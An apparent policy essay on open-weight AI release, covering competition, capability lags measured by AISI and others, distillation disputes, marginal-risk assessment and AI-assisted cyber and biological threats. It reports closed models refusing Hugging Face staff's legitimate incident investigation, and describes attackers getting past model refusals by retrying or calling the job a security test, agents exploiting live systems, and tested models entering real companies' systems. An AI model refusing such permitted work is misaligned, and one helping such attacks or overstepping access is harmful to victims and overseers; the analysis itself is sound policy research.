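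But Widder, Whittaker and West wrote when Meta was the best-known source of open models, and their argument fits 2026 less well in one respect, because two newer companies have gained ground on established laboratories. Moonshot, founded in 2023, has published a model close to the American frontier and asked three of the world's largest companies for a share of their revenue, though it has ties to big technology itself through its backer Alibaba. Anysphere was able to enter the market for programming models without training one from scratch.

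Open release therefore makes the model market more competitive, as long as open models stay close to the best closed ones. It does much less to increase competition in the cloud market, because it helps small hosts but also gives the largest providers another product to sell. Nothing in the evidence suggests that it reduces Nvidia's share of the chip market, and greater use of AI probably increases Nvidia's sales.

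### Access when a supplier withdraws

The case for open release is strongest on access. A company with K3 on its own server can keep using it even if Moonshot goes bankrupt, China restricts exports or US policy changes. A contract with a closed developer can't guarantee this, because a government can override it, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe, a US ally, to build its own system, Galileo. Few countries can afford to do the same for frontier AI. Keeping a copy of a strong open-weight model is much cheaper insurance against losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend it to small and middle powers, along with negotiated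 guarantees of access and the capacity to run models at home.

The insurance is worth little without preparation. A ministry that saves a copy of K3 still needs accelerators, staff and software it has tested with the model. If it plans to rent the accelerators from an American cloud company in an emergency, the US government may still be able to cut off its access. The saved model also won't match the closed model it replaces, at least on the hardest work.

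Governments would struggle to take back copies already in private hands. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, and the effort failed partly because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost. The same is true of model weights, although fewer people can use a 1.56 TB model than could use an encryption program. Hosts are easier to regulate, so open release gives more secure access to institutions with their own machines than to everyone who depends on a host.

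### Political power and the leader's margin

Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, and to make it less likely that one group would monopolise advanced AI. But he warned that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race to build it closer. A laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend four months making its system safe and still finish two months ahead. If openness had cut its lead to two months, the same work would put it two months behind, and a laboratory that badly wanted to win would be tempted to skip it.

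Bostrom was writing about openness in general, and a rival cannot learn how to train the next model from weights alone, but the weights still help. Moonshot published K3's design along with its weights, and credits the new design and training methods with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. It also reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips. Any laboratory with the weights can use K3 for similar work.

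This help is worth most to laboratories behind the frontier, since the leaders already have better models. The leaders' closest rivals are usually each other. In Moonshot's own table, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each beat the other on some tests, so neither had much of a lead over the other for K3 to reduce. Open release matters more if the leaders agree to pause together. Followers with a recent open model could then catch up during the pause, so more companies and governments would have to join the agreement for it to hold.

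A short lead also has an advantage. Davidson and colleagues, whose report on AI-enabled coups described exclusive access as one route to seizing power, fear a group with AI far better than anyone else's. Bostrom worries about a leader with too little time to be careful. Shrinking the lead reduces the first danger but increases the second. People who mainly fear the leader therefore have reason to prefer a short lead, while those who mainly fear an accident caused by haste have reason to prefer a long one, provided they trust whoever holds it.

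When open models are a few months behind, a leading group still has each new system to itself for those months. Whether it could do serious harm in that time depends on how much the system can do and how quickly. Open release protects better against secret loyalties, because an army can choose among several models and inspect their weights, although inspectors could miss a loyalty the developer has hidden well.

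Open release may worsen the danger of open loyalty to one leader. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, the government had to find another supplier or give up the plan. A government with K3.1 Pro on its own servers doesn't need a supplier's permission. Open release gives this independence both to allies who might otherwise be cut off in a trade dispute and to rulers who want to use AI against the public.

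## How long dangerous capabilities take to reach open models

The lag between closed and open models is the time from when a dangerous ability appears in the best closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. Estimates for models released in 2026 range from about two months to about eight, depending on the ability and how the tester measures it. A longer lag gives software companies more time to fix flaws and other organisations more time to improve their defences, but it also reduces the benefit customers get from competition.

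### The UK tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar average success rate.

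GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The three models performed similarly at all four levels of difficulty, including the hardest. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran similar internal tests on open models from January to September 2025, the open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

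The short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on this test. The newest closed models did far better than both. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance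 from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker with $850 could afford ten network runs with Opus or about 700 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if a model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

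Refusals hardly got in the way. V4-Pro turned down a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by asking again.

AISI lists several limits to its study. It did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. These conditions help open and closed models alike, and probably affect the lag less than the number of steps completed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model might stall because of poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The study covers only hacking, and it could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,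 made in April 2026.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models. GLM-5.3 came closer in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and that GLM-5.3 can now do this too. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiments also found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks.

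An open model can gain a dangerous capability before it matches closed models at it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so that test alone shows no lag. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 where closed models were six to seven months earlier.

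### Why the estimates differ

A single open model can be two months behind the frontier on one measure and eight months behind on another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, tests general ability as well as hacking. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability, but similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's general index and reports much shorter lags.

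| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, general ability | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, general ability | about 6 months | about 8 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |

Some of the spread reflects real differences between abilities, because developers choose what to train for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. An ability that gets less attention can lag further. According to Epoch AI, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

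Some of the difference comes from which tests are used. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret, which makes them harder to train for.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. The average lag was four months. If Epoch AI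 had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months. The earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the general gap grew slightly while AISI's hacking gap shrank.

Raschka uses a simpler rule. For each open model, he counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so these releases show no steady trend. By 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. This later figure shows how out of date the best open model is, but the lag at release matters more to defenders because their time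 to prepare ends when the weights come out.

Other published ranges are wider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year, and says that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* repeats it. The study Zhang cites appears to measure only how soon a model that fits on a consumer graphics card can match the frontier. If so, the estimate covers the time until an ability reaches home computers, which is longer than the time until it appears in a model anyone can download.

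A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. Mozilla measured the lag by the length of job a model can complete, and got 4.4 months. The length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any moment their advantage was:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour job, the best open one can manage a job of about seven hours. In Mozilla's fit, the length of job that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, which is faster than for closed models, and the gap would close if both rates continued.

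None of these measures counts the models that laboratories hold back, so the true lags are probably longer.

### From lag to exposure

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today. An open-weight model will have it in L months, and defenders who start work today will need D months to protect against it. The period in which attackers have the ability and defenders are not ready is:

exposure = max(0, D − L)

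If the defenders finish first, the exposure is zero. The table uses AISI's lags of 4 and 7 months with three invented defence times.

| Defence effort | D | Exposure if L = 4 | Exposure if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent fix to one program | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| Patching many systems | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

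The vaccine row uses a lag that AISI measured for hacking, so it only illustrates the arithmetic. The lag for biology could be quite different, and there may be no good defense against some harms, however long defenders have to prepare.

With the 2025 lags of 6 to 10 months, the same nine-month patching effort would have left zero to three months of exposure, compared with two to five months under the shorter lags of 2026. Three extra months of lag cut the patching exposure by 60%, from five months to two, but the vaccine exposure by only 9%. Delaying an open release by a few months is therefore most useful when the defence also takes months. Against a threat that takes years to counter, speeding up the defence is worth more than a short delay.

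Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, letting selected security partners use the model first. The delay shortens the exposure by two weeks at most.

This assumes that defenders start on the first day. If they need two months to discover what a new closed model can do and decide what to fix, the exposure in the patching example rises to between four and seven months. Early testing of closed models is therefore useful even to people who worry only about open ones.

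The lag also gives no protection against flaws discovered after an open model has caught up. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on what *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a victim who only loaded a web page. Since the model was already public, L was zero for each new fix and the exposure equalled D. Defenders can use the lag to fix old flaws, but after that their safety depends on how fast they deliver routine updates.

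### What the formula leaves out

L varies between attackers. It would be zero for a spy agency that stole a closed model's weights, and the agency's victims might not know that their time to prepare had ended. Criminals can also use jailbreaks to get some help from a closed model during the lag.

D varies too, mainly because some defenders get access to the closed model and others don't. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Someone still has to write the fixes and users have to install them, but Glasswing shows that defenders can use the lag productively. A hospital or a foreign government outside the programme benefits when its suppliers fix their software, but it can't use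 the model to check its own systems. Security teams in allied countries were in that position in June, when the US export order cut off their access to Mythos 5.

Some abilities may never reach open models. Developers could stop publishing their best weights, as Alibaba and Meta already have with some models, or an ability could need more computing power than any open developer can afford. In either case, L has no limit, and open release creates no exposure to that ability. If the lag instead stays at six months, open models will still pass any fixed level of danger six months after closed models do.

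The formula also treats defence as useless until it is complete. In practice, exposure declines gradually, because a cloud company may patch its servers within days while a small hospital takes a year.

### Distillation and the allegation against Alibaba

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag because it takes much less time than independent development. Companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Tom's Hardware explains. But developers can't copy a competitor's model until it is available, so distillation alone can't eliminate the lag.

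In a letter dated 10 June 2026 and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic made the accusation to senators and White House officials. Anthropic warned in the letter that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Averaged over the period, each account had about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy ordinary customer might also have, so a company would struggle to detect such a campaign by looking at accounts one at a time.

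Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes a rebuttal from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors.

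China's Commerce Ministry later responded to American accusations that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. According to CSET, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true only if Chinese companies distil Chinese models and not American ones.

The numbers in the letter come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. If they are right, someone collected a great many of Claude's answers under false names, but that doesn't establish what Alibaba did with the answers or how much its models improved. Even a successful campaign would not necessarily shorten the lag for open models, since Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Anthropic's February accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax matters more for open release, because DeepSeek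 and Moonshot publish the weights of leading models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

People also disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models distilled without permission seem comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. If that is right, distillation shortens the measured lag more than the real one. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. AISI's results for the next version, GLM-5.2, would fit the memorandum, since the model kept up on short tasks but fell behind on the long attack.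 However, a model trained without distillation could show the same pattern.

Osmonbekov (2026) points out that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so Anthropic has asked the government for help. A developer can also make a model harder to copy by keeping it off the open market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the developer decides which defenders get to use it.

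## What an open model adds to the risk of cyber and biological attack

An open-weight model can gain a dangerous ability without making attacks much worse. If criminals already get the same help from a closed model, a website or an ordinary hacking tool, the new model gives them little. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. For any one kind of attack, the expected harm is roughly:

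harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The marginal risk is this figure with the release minus the figure without it. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The harm is $5 million. A new open model gives attackers no new techniques, but it reduces the effort each attempt takes, so they make 3,000. The harm rises to $15 million, so the release has added $10 million. If the release also prompts defenders to fix enough old flaws to lower the success rate to 2%, the harm falls to $6 million and the release has added only $1 million.

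### Six steps for judging a release

The standard method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
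3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of that.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse. The analyses of phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biological attack contained no evidence for the fourth step, while those of voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material contained at least some. An incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

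The estimate of added risk depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a closed model sold through an API, but warn against assuming that the closed model's safeguards work. The baseline can also change as new models are released. If each of ten successive releases increases the number of successful attacks by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply attacks by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An assessor who compares each new model only with the previous best open model will miss this cumulative increase.

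The US government used the idea of marginal risk in its first major report on open weights, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024). The agency considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them closely while building the capacity to respond. It recommended the third option and advised against restrictions "at this time" because the evidence of marginal risk was too weak to justify them, but it wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models. It also admitted that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after models with the dangerous ability had been released.

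In 2024, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models made in other countries. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so an American restriction on release would not cover them. The evidence on hacking that the agency was waiting for has also begun to appear.

### Cheap models in real cyberattacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that give a language model hacking tools and let it work through a target by itself. Their makers mostly intended them for security teams testing their own defences. The officials said that combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models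 or illegal API resellers" now let attackers work faster and more persistently at low cost (quoted in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

Artex, a framework that a Chinese security engineer published in August, has caused the most alarm. It has no model of its own and can use almost any, including Claude and GPT. The FBI examined copies of Artex under attackers' control and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports the bureau's explanation that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and do not visibly refuse if the user describes the job as a security test. Some break-ins took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access.

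Attackers who exploit known flaws don't need the best model. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites an independent evaluation in which the open-weight Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with leading closed models on structured hacking tasks, though it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Attackers don't need to retrain the model either. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can open a new session and try again. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

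This is good evidence that attackers use these models, but weaker evidence of how much harm the open weights added. The FBI's finding does not separate attackers who run DeepSeek on their own machines from those who pay DeepSeek or another host for access. Closing off the weights would inconvenience only the first group. The framework may also have mattered more than the models. Capable open models were available well before Artex, yet as late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

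Attackers also had alternatives to open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises an Anthropic report on 832 accounts that misused its closed models, about two-thirds of which used them to write malware. One state-sponsored group had turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an autonomous attack platform. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to search for more credentials. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought or stolen access to closed ones.

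Closed models are less secure for attackers because the developer can cut off their access. In 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that it had cut off several state-backed hacking groups, and that it could not have done so if they had been running its models on their own hardware. NTIA replied, reasonably at the time, that these groups had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. The FBI's finding suggests that many attackers now choose open models. These attackers are also harder to count, since Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models and nobody sees what happens on a private server.

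### How much ordinary security can prevent

NCSC officials do not think the attacks call for a new kind of defence. None of the weaknesses was new, and the officials wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the frameworks also try so many things so quickly that they set off alarms. If every organisation patched its systems promptly, checked its access controls and took unneeded machines off the internet, cheap open models would add little to the risk from the current kind of attack.

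Many organisations will not do this soon. British organisations are exposed to weaknesses that AI can now find because of "tech on the cheap", according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Rich and secretive organisations have trouble too. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), US officials believe that hackers tied to China most likely carried out recent breaches of systems used by the two agencies, and that they used Artex. Artex typically bombards its targets with attacks on known, unpatched flaws. Officials have not said which model the hackers used, and it was unclear how serious the breaches were. In any case, a state with its own AI industry would lose little if open weights disappeared, though small criminal groups would lose more.

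The NCSC's reassurance also covers only the attacks it has seen, and the agency warns that later frameworks may be harder to detect. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An attacker with a model that strong would not have to rely on victims failing to install updates. The NCSC now advises organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours.

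### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

The main fear in biology is that a model could guide someone without training through the work of producing a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information is already public, so a model adds to the risk only if it helps people find, understand or apply that information better than the internet does. Researchers can test this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do.

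Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, and neither found a significant effect. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation had teams plan a biological attack, and expert judges found the plans about equally workable whether or not the team had a language model. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. Accuracy with the model was higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, differences that could easily have arisen by chance.

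Models have improved greatly since then, and so has people's performance with them on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets allowed a comparison with experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

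Laboratory work is different because it depends on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus in a laboratory. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading language models. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

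The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Results on the individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 therefore did not give novices the skills of a virologist. They probably helped a little, but may not have helped at all.

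The participants used closed models, but open models such as GLM-5.2 have since caught up with that generation in general ability. If they have also caught up in biology, the trial is a fair guide to what the open models of mid-2026 could do for a novice, though it cannot establish what later models will do. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with hands-on lab work and might gain more from a model's knowledge.

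Someone who wants to build a pathogen usually needs materials, equipment and synthetic DNA, and suppliers can check who is ordering what. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be the main obstacle to an attack, in which case controls at these later stages could do more good than controls on models. This is a reason to strengthen the later controls whatever the policy on open weights, though they work less well if a model can help its user get around them.

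### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights, which Nvidia hosts, accept that released models carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this in a statement on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders.

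The signatories' argument holds only if three things are true. First, attackers can get strong AI without open weights; otherwise, withholding the weights would keep it from them. Second, defenders can't get enough help from closed models. Third, defenders can turn a model's help into protection about as quickly as attackers can turn it into attacks.

The first claim is partly true, because people steal and resell access to closed models. The best evidence for the second is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when closed models refused to help the company's staff investigate and an open Chinese model did the work. But closed models also help defenders. The organisations that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing used one to find thousands of vulnerabilities, and the British government has used frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems, as Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier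 AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*. Open weights matter most to defenders whom a closed developer would refuse, overlook or charge too much.

The third is the weakest. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A defender's agent often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Martin reports that Chismon considers the problem unsolved. By November, according to Johnson, US policymakers were dealing with outages that hurried patching seemed to have partly caused.

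Chismon's argument applies to both open and closed models. It suggests that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now, but does not show that withholding weights would remove that advantage. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. The balance could also shift towards defenders over time, because each flaw they fix stays fixed and attackers have to find new ones.

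Amodei's strongest example is biology. He worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. His claim about defence is well supported. The first vaccines arrived within a year of the outbreak, which was unusually fast, but by then the virus had spread around the world, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. If defence is that slow, people would remain exposed for years, regardless of how many months open models lag behind closed ones.

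The claim about attack has much less support, since the laboratory trial found only a modest benefit. Amodei presents it as a worry about sufficiently capable models and wants rigorous tests to settle it. Some defences also don't depend on knowing the particular virus, so governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for unfamiliar pathogens before an attack. These measures would shorten the delay, but most countries have not taken them on the scale a severe pandemic would demand. The signatories have no answer on this point. Their argument about defenders does not apply to disease because it is about software, where someone with a good model can write a fix in an afternoon.

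### Anthropic's three measures and who would profit

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The statement adds that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei's main concern is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, and it makes no difference to that danger whether the government publishes the weights. Anthropic proposes three measures instead:

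- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

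Anthropic could benefit commercially from chip controls, which slow its Chinese competitors, and from limits on distillation, which protect its product from imitation. Testing could also help it, because a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one whose models are just capable enough to need it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei conceded that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the aim.

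The other side has as much at stake. Nvidia would lose sales under stricter chip controls. Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI develop open models, and Hugging Face distributes them. CrowdStrike, whose analyst described how hackers use open models, sells protection against hackers. Google and OpenAI signed the letter a few days late, though they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. A company with Anthropic's business model could therefore support the letter, although signing it committed them to very little. Since both camps would profit from their own advice, the dispute has to be settled on the evidence, which is stronger for Amodei on biology than on hacking.

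### Faults that stay in the copies

Amodei also worries about alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A model with an alignment fault can do damage even without a malicious user. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The developer of a closed model can retrain it and replace the faulty version for everyone, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

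The fault can also spread to models that other people build from the original. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. Further training might accidentally remove a fault from some of them and leave it in many others.

Users of an open model can, however, look for the fault and try to fix it without waiting for the developer. This helps skilled users once somebody has noticed the fault, but it doesn't fix copies whose owners never hear of it. How serious this is depends on how much damage a misaligned model could do, and people disagree widely about that. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover scenarios out of their framework because they considered them speculative.

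### Who has to prove what

Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who previously ran public policy for the open-model developer Stability AI, thinks those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. He argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He would give less weight to risk estimates that nobody can be confident in. Governments don't restrict electricity or the web over unproven dangers, he argues, and keeping the best models closed would leave a handful of companies in control of them.

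When Brooks wrote this in August 2025, the best models seemed to offer attackers "only negligible advantages". That is no longer true of hacking, though it might still be true of biology. Brooks's principle still holds, because it allows restrictions once the evidence is good enough. It also permits a rule requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government testers and document their decision. This rule is close to Amodei's third measure.

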